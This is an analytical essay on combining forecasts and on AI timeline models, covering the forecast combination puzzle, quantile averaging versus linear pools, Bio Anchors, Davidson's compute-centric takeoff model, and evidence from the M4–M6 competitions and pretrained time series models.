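An equal-weight average treats its best and worst members alike. Giving more weight to the better ones ought to help, and statisticians worked out the best weights more than fifty years ago. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, the best weight on the first is:

w = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

Suppose the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 1.2 = 0.6, so the better forecast gets a weight w of 0.84 / 1.24, or about 0.68, and the other gets 0.32. The combination has an error variance of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for equal weights and 1 for the better forecast alone. Equal weights therefore achieve about 70 percent of the possible reduction in error variance relative to the better forecast, without using any information about which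 forecast is better.

Getting the remaining gain of 0.04 requires knowing the variances and the covariance, which in practice a forecaster has to estimate from past errors. If the estimated weight differs from the best one by d, the error variance rises by 1.24 × d². Once the weight is off by more than 0.18 in either direction, equal weights would have done better. If past errors are normally distributed and independent from one period to the next, it takes about two dozen past forecasts before estimated weights can be expected to do as well as equal weights. Estimation gets harder with more forecasters, since ten of them have 10 variances and 45 covariances.

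In real data, forecasts combined using estimated weights often do worse than those combined using equal weights. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, and Wang and colleagues found it repeatedly in later research. In one study of forecasts of economic growth and unemployment, few weighting schemes beat the plain average.

Most explanations concern the error introduced by estimating weights. Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that when the best weights are equal or nearly equal, estimating them just adds noise. They thought the effect was small but large enough to explain the puzzle. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) restates their result for the case where equal weights are exactly right. In that case, the extra squared error from estimating weights is roughly the average squared gap between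 the estimated-weight and equal-weight forecasts, so it cannot be negative.

Claeskens and colleagues extended the argument in 2016. The usual derivation of the best weights treats them as fixed numbers, but estimated weights vary with the data. If the weights and the forecasts come from the same data, they can be correlated, which can bias the combination even when each forecast is unbiased. The combination's variance can also be larger than with fixed weights. In 2011, Elliott calculated how much the best weights could gain over equal ones and found that the gain was often smaller than the accuracy lost by estimating the weights, as it easily can be in the example above.

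Frazier and colleagues blame the puzzle on how researchers usually build and test combinations. Researchers first fit each model to the data, then hold the models fixed while they fit the weights. Frazier and colleagues proved that after these two steps, standard tests of accuracy have very little power to distinguish one set of weights from another, because uncertainty about the models obscures the difference. In one simulation with two forecasts, the best weight on one was 0.25, but a test comparing the estimated best weights with equal weights detected the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. When it was feasible to fit the models and weights together in one step, the puzzle disappeared, including in an example using daily returns on the S&P 500.

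If they are right, some of the studies that found no advantage in estimated weights were too weak to detect one. That is a problem for the claim that equal weights are generally best. It matters less for AI timelines, because the solution requires a record of outcomes and models that the forecaster can refit. AI timelines have no such record, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts can't be refitted.

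Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, raise an objection that applies more directly to AI. They note that in many published comparisons, experts had already removed the poor forecasts, which makes equal weights look safer than they are. Researchers may also be less likely to report the plain average when it does badly. In one of the paper's examples, one forecast uses the true cause of the outcome and the other ignores it. If the cause accounts for half the variation in the outcome, averaging the two produces a squared error 25 percent higher than using the better forecast alone.

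They also found that adding a redundant forecast can change how well the plain average performs. If seven of ten timeline forecasts extrapolate the same time-horizon data, for example, an equal-weight average gives those data 70 percent of the weight. Choosing which forecasts to include is therefore an implicit way of weighting them.

### Averaging dates

A timeline spreads probability over many years, so someone who wants to average several timelines has to decide what to average. These are the three AI Futures authors' forecasts for the Automated Coder from August 2026, with the average of each column:

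| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Average of the dates | February 2027 | December 2028 | May 2050 |

The quickest method is to average Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, which gives December 2028. But this discards most of their disagreement. Their medians are only about two years apart, but Kokotajlo gives a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder arrives after April 2030, while Lifland gives that almost 50 percent and gives a 10 percent chance that it arrives after October 2070.

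The last row averages the forecasts at each percentile, a method called quantile averaging. The alternative, called a linear pool, is to choose a date and average the probabilities that the forecasters give for it. For arrival by April 2030, Kokotajlo gives 90 percent and the other two give more than 50, so the pool gives at least 63 percent. For arrival after January 2050, or never, Halstead gives 10 percent, Lifland between 10 and 50, and Kokotajlo less than 10, so the pool gives between 7 and 23 percent. The pool's median depends on how each forecaster spreads the probability between the dates in the table. If they spread it evenly, the median is also about December 2028.

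The methods agree about the middle of the distribution, but an extreme opinion affects them very differently. If Lifland's last date were 2170 instead of 2070, the average in that column would move from 2050 to 2083. If he gave more than a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder never arrives, he would have no date for that column, and the average could not be calculated. In a linear pool, a "never" counts as zero probability for every date, and none of the three forecasters can change any pooled probability by more than a third.

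The two methods also differ in how uncertain the result is. The variance of an equal-weight linear pool is:

variance of the pool = average variance of the members + average squared distance of their means from the pooled mean

Suppose two forecasts have mean arrival dates of 2030 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Averaging their probabilities gives a mean of 2035 and a variance of 25 + 25 = 50, so the standard deviation is 7.1 years. If both forecasts are normal distributions, averaging their quantiles gives the same mean but keeps the standard deviation at 5 years.

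The extra width helps if the forecasters are overconfident but hurts if they are well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Krüger shows that pooling well-calibrated forecasts makes the result underconfident, and that the problem grows with their disagreement. Quantile averaging can be better calibrated, though it also fails a stricter test of calibration. Wang and colleagues note that a pool of overconfident people who largely agree may stay overconfident, which is a danger for AI forecasters who rely on the same few sources of evidence.

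A median also limits the influence of extreme answers, and many surveys of AI researchers report one. Researchers have not settled whether the mean or the median usually predicts better. Some use a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme answers before averaging.

### Pooled AGI forecasts in use

The forecasting website Metaculus pools predictions from the public. In mid-2026 its users expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first general one in November 2030. The range shown for the second date was March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people had forecast that date, but the formula above suggests that their number matters less than how independently they think.

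Panels of experts give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. The date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers was also 2047, but for that survey's own milestone.

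The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, as judged by a majority of the panel. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Taken at face value, these medians imply that the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 80 percent of 50 percent, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, around 2057 or 2058.

The Metaculus and expert panel medians differ by about twenty years, partly because the two groups define AGI differently. Metaculus forecasters predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. The panel's AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. It must also outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks. Averaging the two medians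 would give a date of about 2040, which would not be a forecast for either definition.

Both groups' answers can also change quickly. In October 2022, Metaculus users' median for AGI was 2039, and in less than four years it moved about eight years earlier. Ordinary disagreement among individual users would be unlikely to move the median of such a large group nearly that far, so the change must have come mainly from news that reached most of them.

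### Averaging across models

Averaging can also combine models. In early 2023 the research group Epoch AI reviewed ten well-known forecasts of transformative or general AI, five from explicit models and five from human judgment. Staff weighted each one by how much they trusted it. Among the models, they gave half the weight to Cotra's biological anchors and 28 percent to "semi-informative priors", a method that treats AI research as a long series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next one will succeed.

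The pooled results, now almost four years old, were far apart:

| | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Five judgments | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool and the judgments with the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If one person says 50 percent and another says 1 percent, the linear pool gives 25.5 percent. Their odds are 1 and 1/99, which have a geometric mean of about 0.1, or a probability of about 9 percent. The geometric method gives much more influence to people who are nearly certain, which is sensible only if they have good reason to be.

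Epoch AI warned that the models' pooled dates depended heavily on the weights, and even more on the method of pooling. One reason is that the pooled probability rises by only about half a percentage point a year between 2050 and 2100, so a change of five points moves the median by about nine years. The staff's weights also varied a lot, with one person giving biological anchors 42 percent and another giving it 83 percent.

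Averaging dates would have been worse because one of the five models had a median later than the year 3000. Even with a weight of 3 percent, that model would have made the weighted average of medians at least 27 years later than if its median had been 2100.

The judgments also overlapped with the models. One of the five was Cotra's updated forecast, which still relied on the biological anchors model, so averaging the two groups would have counted her model at least twice.

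The AI Futures Project averages within its own model. For the August 2026 forecasts, each author assigned weights to three ways of setting the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder: time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. But the three methods share everything in the model except this compute threshold, so a mistake in the projected rate of progress would affect all three dates, and averaging them would not remove it.

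### Allowing for the model being wrong

A forecast based on one model looks more certain than it is because it ignores the possibility that another model is right. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019) cites research on whether the death penalty deters murder, in which estimates ranged from 21 lives saved per execution to 64 lost, depending on the researchers' assumptions. Someone who saw only one of those models would not have known how much the estimate depended on the choice of model.

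Steel's preferred solution is Bayesian model averaging. It starts with a probability that each model is correct, updates those probabilities according to how well each model predicted the data, and uses the results as weights. Wang and colleagues point out that the method assumes one of the models on the list is true. As data accumulate, it puts almost all the weight on whichever model fits best, even if every model is wrong.

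AI forecasters usually use their judgment to decide how much probability to set aside for the chance that their model is wrong in a way they haven't thought of. Suppose a forecaster's model gives an 80 percent chance of a milestone by 2030, and the forecaster would say 20 percent without it. If the forecaster trusts the model at 70 percent, the combined probability is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20, or 62 percent.

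Lifland made such an allowance in April 2025. Two versions of the model behind *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder. He set his own median at 2030 because the model might have a poor framework or omit important factors, and because other methods seemed to give later dates.

Allowing for error can make a forecast earlier as well as later. Lifland moved the newer model's date for the Automated Coder later by about a year and a half. But in January 2026 he put Top-Expert-Dominating AI a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

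The size of these adjustments is as hard to justify from data as the weights in any other average of timelines. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected even the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. If they were right, the 2025 model's date was closer than Lifland's more cautious one, and he made his forecast worse by allowing for the model's errors.

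## The case for elaborate timeline models

Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, thinks that averaging is the wrong way to use a good model. In a review posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), he criticized people who get one date from her biological anchors model ("Bio Anchors"), get another by extrapolating world economic output, and average the two. He compared Bio Anchors to climate scientists' models, and ranked it above extrapolating AI performance or polling "people with vaguely related credentials". He thinks everyone should start from some version of Cotra's model and adjust it for whatever it leaves out.

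Other admirers made more modest claims about the model. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called it the best available method for estimating when such AI will arrive. At the time, he ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the report. But he considered the model's complexity and many assumptions weaknesses, and pointed out that Bio Anchors has almost no history, unlike climate models, which many experts have worked on for decades.

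### Why a trend needs a threshold

Nobody has a series of past measurements of AGI. A forecaster can extend the trend in computing power, revenue or time horizon, but the trend gives a date for AGI only once someone decides what value corresponds to AGI.

Cotra chose to work with training compute partly because it is easier to measure than data or ideas, according to Epoch AI's guide to her model. Another reason is that many successful AI algorithms had existed for decades before researchers had enough computing power to make them competitive. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train one "transformative" model, whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

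A trend line doesn't help with estimating a threshold, although a skeptic could reply that a threshold is only one number and that anyone can add one to a trend line. The AI Futures Project's revenue extrapolation does this, with a threshold of $100 trillion a year. Bio Anchors is similar, but most of Cotra's work went into estimating the threshold, which is how much compute AGI needs. Once she had estimated that and how fast compute is growing, finding the date was "simple division", according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's retrospective from 2026.

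### How Bio Anchors sets the threshold

Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce a brain. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

More than half the weight in her forecast rests on three "neural network" anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* goes through the steps. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does roughly the work of one FLOP, so the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra guessed that AI would be ten times less efficient, which raises the figure to 10¹⁶. If each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) accounts for about 10 of those FLOP, the network needs 10¹⁵ parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Cotra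 then used past machine-learning projects to estimate how much training a network of that size needs:

training compute ≈ 10³⁰ × H FLOP

H, the "effective horizon", is roughly how many seconds of experience the network must process before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. It is unrelated to METR's time horizon. H is about a second for playing a slot machine and might be ten years for starting a company. Cotra didn't know which value AGI would need, so she used three ranges: 1 to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to a million, and a million to a billion. The logarithmic midpoint of the medium range is about 30,000 seconds, or nine hours, which gives a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

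Cotra's lifetime anchor uses the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Her evolution anchor uses the computation all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. She estimated this by multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each, treating the average animal as a nematode worm. Her genome anchor assumes a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but trained over a long horizon.

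After adjusting each anchor for evidence from existing AI systems, Cotra had these estimates of the compute needed with 2020 algorithms:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
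| More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgments of how plausible each anchor is. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the biology narrows down the threshold much less than readers might expect from the detailed calculations.

### How Bio Anchors turns the threshold into a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, the medium-horizon requirement would have cost $300,000 trillion, roughly 3,000 times the yearly output of the world economy. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

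- **Algorithms:** the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- **Hardware:** the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after a fall of about a millionfold.
- **Spending:** the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost then doubles every two years, up to 1 percent of the yearly output of the largest national economy, which itself grows 3 percent a year.

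A simplified calculation shows how these produce a date. By 2025 the price of compute has halved twice, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed every 2.5 years, that is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon requirement is about 19 million times larger, or 24 doublings away. Higher spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, and better hardware and algorithms add 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, 24 doublings take a little over 18 years. Spending reaches its limit around 2042, which delays the date slightly, to about 2044. The same arithmetic gives 2037 for the short horizon and 2054 for the long one.

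The full model treats each anchor as a wide range of possible requirements. For each year, it calculates the chance under each anchor that a developer can afford the requirement, multiplies that chance by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results. In the simplified calculation, a developer in 2044 can afford exactly the median requirement under the medium-horizon anchor. The chance under that anchor is therefore 50 percent, which multiplied by its 30 percent weight adds 15 percentage points to the total.

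According to Epoch AI, the full model gave about an 8 percent chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, later than in the simplified calculation, partly because the full model allows for slowing progress in hardware and algorithms. Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that this estimate was close to her overall view in 2020, because other approaches to the question did little to change it.

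### Inputs that cannot keep growing

Modelers also argue that a trend line doesn't show the limits on what drives it. In the simplified calculation, the three trends together make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. Extrapolating effective compute alone gives the same dates as the model until 2042, when spending reaches its limit and growth falls to about 1.8-fold a year. The slowdown changes the medium-horizon date by less than a year. For the long horizon, extrapolation gives 2050, four years earlier than the model's 2054.

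A limit on an input matters only if the milestone would come after the limit is reached. Even then, a forecaster could account for it by changing the slope of the trend line in 2042, which adds just one number. But choosing 2042 instead of 2032 requires a separate analysis of spending, which is already a small structural model.

A nearer limit makes the argument stronger. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) noted that developers can enlarge their biggest training runs by using a larger share of the world's AI chips. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that this share could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that by 2030 it could grow only another 10- to 100-fold. As the share approached its limit, he expected growth in the effective compute of the largest run to fall from about fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, not counting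 any help from AI. A trend line fitted to years when the share was rising would therefore overestimate later growth.

### What Davidson's model adds

Bio Anchors treats progress in hardware and algorithms as trends that continue regardless of research spending. Davidson made both depend on research effort, using growth models from economics in which progress gets harder as it accumulates. From past data, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of compute per dollar. For software research, each doubling produces about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, though he called the estimate of past spending behind that figure shaky. He also assumed that spending on research and chips grows faster after investors "wake up", which happens once AI could readily automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic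 value in 2020.

His other main change was to let AI contribute to research before it reaches AGI. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks would need 10³², or 10,000 times less. He thought the gap could be anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold. At each step, the model:

1. multiplies algorithmic efficiency, compute per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run
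2. uses that to determine what share of tasks AI can automate
3. adds the AI's work to human research
4. calculates how much algorithms, hardware and spending improve before the next step

If AI automates half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each. Output rises further if AI does far more of its half than people did, but the tasks that only people can do limit the gain. In a simplified version of Davidson's model, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating a fifth multiplies it by between 1.25 and about 2.

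Under Davidson's best guesses, getting from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them would take about 12 years with human investment alone, and about 5 with help from AI. He then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameter values. The median date for full automation was 2043, with a 10 percent chance of it happening by 2030 and at least a 10 percent chance of it taking until 2100 or later. The Bio Anchors median was 2053, although both models used the same distribution for the compute required. In a comparison using his best guesses, Davidson attributed about six years of the difference between the models to help from AI and about two to faster growth in spending.

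The best argument for building Davidson's model is that it can include a feedback effect that has barely begun, which a curve fitted to past data can't pick up. Simpler methods can still represent acceleration. A trend line can get steeper over time, and Kokotajlo's small model of coding uplift represents acceleration with three parameters.

The model can also produce results that are hard to see by extrapolating a trend line. If the requirement for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap between 20 percent automation and AGI makes AGI arrive earlier, because AI becomes useful for research sooner. In an earlier summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson found that shortening the period between the two milestones by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

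But many of the numbers behind the feedback are guesses. Davidson used the words "wild guess" for his estimate of how far a shortage of equipment would hold back automated research, and "hacky" for his assumptions about investment. He also left out AI's need for training data and the delay between developing an AI and using it. His forecast also still depends heavily on the threshold. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034, about as much as it had moved between Bio Anchors and his own model.

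### Finding the source of a disagreement

A written model lets critics say which assumption they reject and what difference it makes. Kokotajlo, for example, thought the distribution for the compute requirement in Bio Anchors should be much lower. He also argued that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck could still use the model by raising the requirement and changing how fast it falls. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changed as few of Cotra's parameters as possible, so that readers could see where he and Cotra differed.

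The superforecasters in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* disagreed with Cotra in the other direction. They had predicted hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Putting their median answers into her model, while keeping her distribution for the compute requirement, moved its median from 2050 to about 2090. The model turned a disagreement about distant dates, which they could have argued over without learning much, into questions about prices and budgets that they could check within a few years.

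A trend line with a threshold is even easier to criticize, since it has only two or three numbers, but people can't use it to separate a dispute about money from one about algorithms. Separating them is more useful when people have different evidence about each than when they are guessing about both.

A complicated model can also make it hard to predict what a change will do. Astral Codex Ten altered several of Cotra's inputs at once, including the weights on the anchors, the limit on spending and the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, because changes that pushed the date earlier partly cancelled others that pushed it later. The small shift is therefore not good evidence that the forecast is robust, and the superforecasters' inputs moved the median by 40 years.

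The choice of structure can matter even more than the inputs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) also builds a forecast from many parts. It lists the steps necessary for AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and combines their probabilities. The result is below 1 percent by 2043, while Davidson's model gave about 50 percent by the same year for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks.

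Their milestone is more demanding, but their method also tends to produce low probabilities. Ten necessary steps with a 60 percent chance each have a combined chance of 0.6 percent. In Davidson's model, by contrast, faster growth in spending can make up for slow progress in algorithms.

### Flawed models as decision aids

People have to make some decisions before anyone can produce a reliable forecast. A foundation has to decide how much to spend on AI risk this year, and even without a model it will be assuming something about dates, perhaps just that little will change soon. Astral Codex Ten argues that people who dismiss an imperfect forecast often carry on as if AGI were far away, although the forecast could be wrong in either direction. It recommends treating such models as small updates that turn "near-total uncertainty into merely partial uncertainty". Bio Anchors is a good candidate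 for that treatment, because its median now looks far too late.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the biological anchors model while agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard of it. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a response to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, described it as a tool for informing timelines and not a complete method for producing them. The model can be used as a bound because training a single giant network is an unusually crude way to build AI. Epoch AI suggests that the date when this becomes affordable is a soft upper limit, since researchers may well find a cheaper way first.

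Davidson's results show why a bound on AGI's arrival date might survive large errors. When he raised the compute requirement a millionfold, from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP, and also widened the gap before AGI, his date moved only from 2038 to 2050. Which requirement is right wouldn't matter to someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI before 2060, but it would to someone deciding whether to spend ten years training for a career in AI policy. Even the bound depends on spending continuing to grow quickly and hardware continuing to improve quickly, as the 2090 median from the superforecasters' inputs shows.

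Davidson's model also gives decision-makers a warning sign that full automation is near, which is faster algorithmic progress. In his median results, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every 0.2 years when it is one year away. A plain trend with a threshold gives no such warning, because its growth rate never changes. The warning might come too late to be much use, though, since most of the acceleration happens in the last two years.

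The main objection to the decision-aid defense is that detail makes people trust a forecast more than they should. Cotra tried to prevent this by asking readers not to spread her key graphics widely, because many of the estimates were still changing. But Epoch AI reported in 2022 that her Bio Anchors draft had already informed work on AI governance and had probably influenced many AI safety researchers. It also reported that few people were likely to have read all of the draft's more than 200 pages. Many users of Bio Anchors would probably have failed Green and Armstrong's test of explaining how the forecast was made.

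Astral Codex Ten questioned how closely the results agreed. It called most of Cotra's numbers "kind of made up", yet four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, which was roughly the date that Metaculus and surveyed experts were predicting. These methods may all have found the truth, or people may adjust their guesses until the answer looks reasonable. Some of the agreement is arithmetic, because when effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold change in the compute required moves the date by less than eight years. Agreement between anchors is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

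Modelers can reduce the problem by publishing a simple calculation next to the full one. Davidson did this for the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. A toy model that assumed no help from AI gave 8 years, the full model with his best guesses gave 5, and the median of the random runs was 3. A reader who doesn't trust the feedback from that help can use the 8-year figure.

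## When complexity has paid off, and whether AI timelines meet the conditions

Nobody can fully score Davidson's model, or the toy version published with it, until AI can automate all cognitive tasks. In other fields, researchers have scored complex methods against simple ones many thousands of times, and since 2018 the complex methods have often won. Whether those wins are a reason to trust an elaborate AI timeline depends on why the complex methods won.

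### The M4 competition

The first three M competitions gave forecasters little reason to prefer complex methods. The fourth, M4, held in 2018, was much larger, with 100,000 series and 61 methods. Its organizers compared the entries with a simple benchmark, the plain average of three exponential smoothing methods. Makridakis and Petropoulos report that sixteen methods beat this benchmark and that the winner's average percentage error was 9.4 percent lower than the benchmark's. The winner's error was 19.3 percent lower than that of a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast.

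Complexity alone was not enough, as all six entries that relied purely on machine learning lost to the benchmark. According to the organizers, only one of the six beat the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The runner-up averaged seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, using weights that an algorithm learned. Learned weights often do worse than equal ones, but this algorithm had a huge number of series to learn from.

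The winner was Slawek Smyl, a forecaster at Uber. As Smyl (2020) explains in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, the method has four steps:

1. Exponential smoothing estimates the current level of each series and, if the series has seasons, a factor for each season.
2. The program divides recent values by the level and the seasonal factors and takes logarithms, so that a series in the millions looks like a series in the tens.
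3. A neural network, trained on many series at once, predicts how the adjusted values will continue.
4. The program reverses the adjustments to get a forecast in the original units.

In symbols, with x for the network's output:

forecast = level × seasonal factor × eˣ

Suppose a shop's sales have a level of 108.3 and a December factor of 1.5. If the network's output for December is 0.02, which means about 2 percent growth, the forecast is 108.3 × 1.5 × 1.02, or about 166 units.

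Each series has its own smoothing parameters, but many series share one network, and training adjusts both together to reduce forecast errors. A shop's 40 months of sales, for example, would be too little data to show how growth usually fades, so the network learns from thousands of series, which Smyl calls "cross-learning". Smyl also averaged the forecasts of many trained copies of the network, and chose the settings by hiding the end of each series and predicting it. The winning method still relied on exponential smoothing and averaging.

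The margin over the best simple methods was also small. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) note in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that the two best M4 entries were about as accurate as the median of four statistical methods.

### Retail sales and financial markets

Complex methods won more clearly in M5, which ran in 2020. Teams predicted daily sales at ten Walmart stores over 28 days. The 42,840 series ranged from one product in one store to all products in all stores. Teams also received prices, a calendar of holidays and other events, and the days on which each state let people buy food with government benefits. The winner, a South Korean undergraduate with little knowledge of forecasting, had an error 22.4 percent lower than that of the best exponential smoothing benchmark.

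The winner used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups using tests such as whether the day is a Saturday or whether the price has fallen, and makes one prediction for each group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each predicting part of the error left by the earlier ones. The winner trained 220 boosted models on data from many products, an approach called cross-learning, and forecast each product in each store with an equally weighted average of six of them. According to Makridakis and colleagues, essentially all of the top 50 teams used cross-learning.

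Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5 percent, beat exponential smoothing, and most teams' errors were more than 13 percent larger than that method's. Many teams submitted only once and may not have tried very hard, so a serious effort probably had a better than 7.5 percent chance of beating it. But a company that picked a team at random would probably have done better with exponential smoothing. Someone who relies on an AI timeline model is in a similar position, because they have to choose the model before anyone knows which one is best.

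The advantage also depended on what the teams were predicting. For total sales, the top 50 teams had on average 40 percent less error than exponential smoothing. For individual products, where sales are far more random, they had only about 3 percent less. AI progress resembles total sales in having a strong trend, but M5's teams had more than five years of daily data and forecast only four weeks ahead.

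In M6, a financial forecasting competition, teams predicted how 100 publicly traded assets would perform relative to one another, and chose investments, before the results existed. They found it very hard to beat the market consistently. Staněk (2025) found that, given how many teams took part, even the best investment results could have been luck. One explanation is that traders exploit patterns that predict prices until those patterns disappear, which would leave few patterns for a more complex model to use.

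### Pretrained forecasting models

Time series foundation models, a newer type of method, train once on a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without being fitted to each. One of the most accurate is Timestral, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026. Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) report in *Timestral* that the largest version has 209 million parameters. On GIFT-Eval, a set of 97 forecasting tasks, it had 34 percent less error than a seasonal no-change forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season.

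A second set of 100 tasks, described in *fev-bench* (2025), allows a comparison with older methods:

| Method | Error compared with seasonal no-change |
|---|---|
| Timestral (largest version) | 39% lower |
| Chronos-2, another pretrained model | 36% lower |
| Combination of four statistical methods | 16% lower |
| Automatic ARIMA | 12% lower |
| Straight line from the first value to the last | 18% higher |

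The combination of four statistical methods roughly matched the best entries in M4. Timestral's error is about 28 percent lower than the combination's, although Timestral can also use outside variables, which the combination ignores. The straight line did worst, which shows that a simple method can be a bad choice. But it ignores seasonal patterns, which matter in many of these series, so its result here is weak evidence about how well it would work for AI progress.

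Pretrained models may have seen some of the test data during training. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) points out that only data recorded after a model's release are certain to be new to it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, add that developers who repeatedly use the same public tests may tune their models to those tests.

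The results are more mixed on new data. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for ten live sources, including weather, river flow and web traffic, before the outcomes existed. Over about a month, most pretrained models beat the classical methods. But Chronos-2, which had ranked first among the pretrained models on three fixed benchmarks, fell close to the bottom for probability forecasts. Another pretrained model, Toto-1.0, had a worse average rank for squared error than all four classical methods.

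*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 on 101 macroeconomic series that were newer than its documented training data. Its accuracy was not statistically significantly different from that of the classical methods. This is probably the closest of these tests to AI forecasting, since economic series tend to be short and to change slowly. The large benchmarks include few such tasks. Only four of the 100 tasks in *fev-bench* use yearly data, and those four require forecasts five years ahead.

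### Why weather models work

Weather forecasting is the best-known success of elaborate models. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and use satellites, balloons and ground stations to estimate the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each cell. A computer then applies the laws of motion, heat and gases to calculate how every cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this step until it has a forecast for next week. A weather model has far more parts than any AI timeline model, but physicists had established its main equations before anyone used them to forecast.

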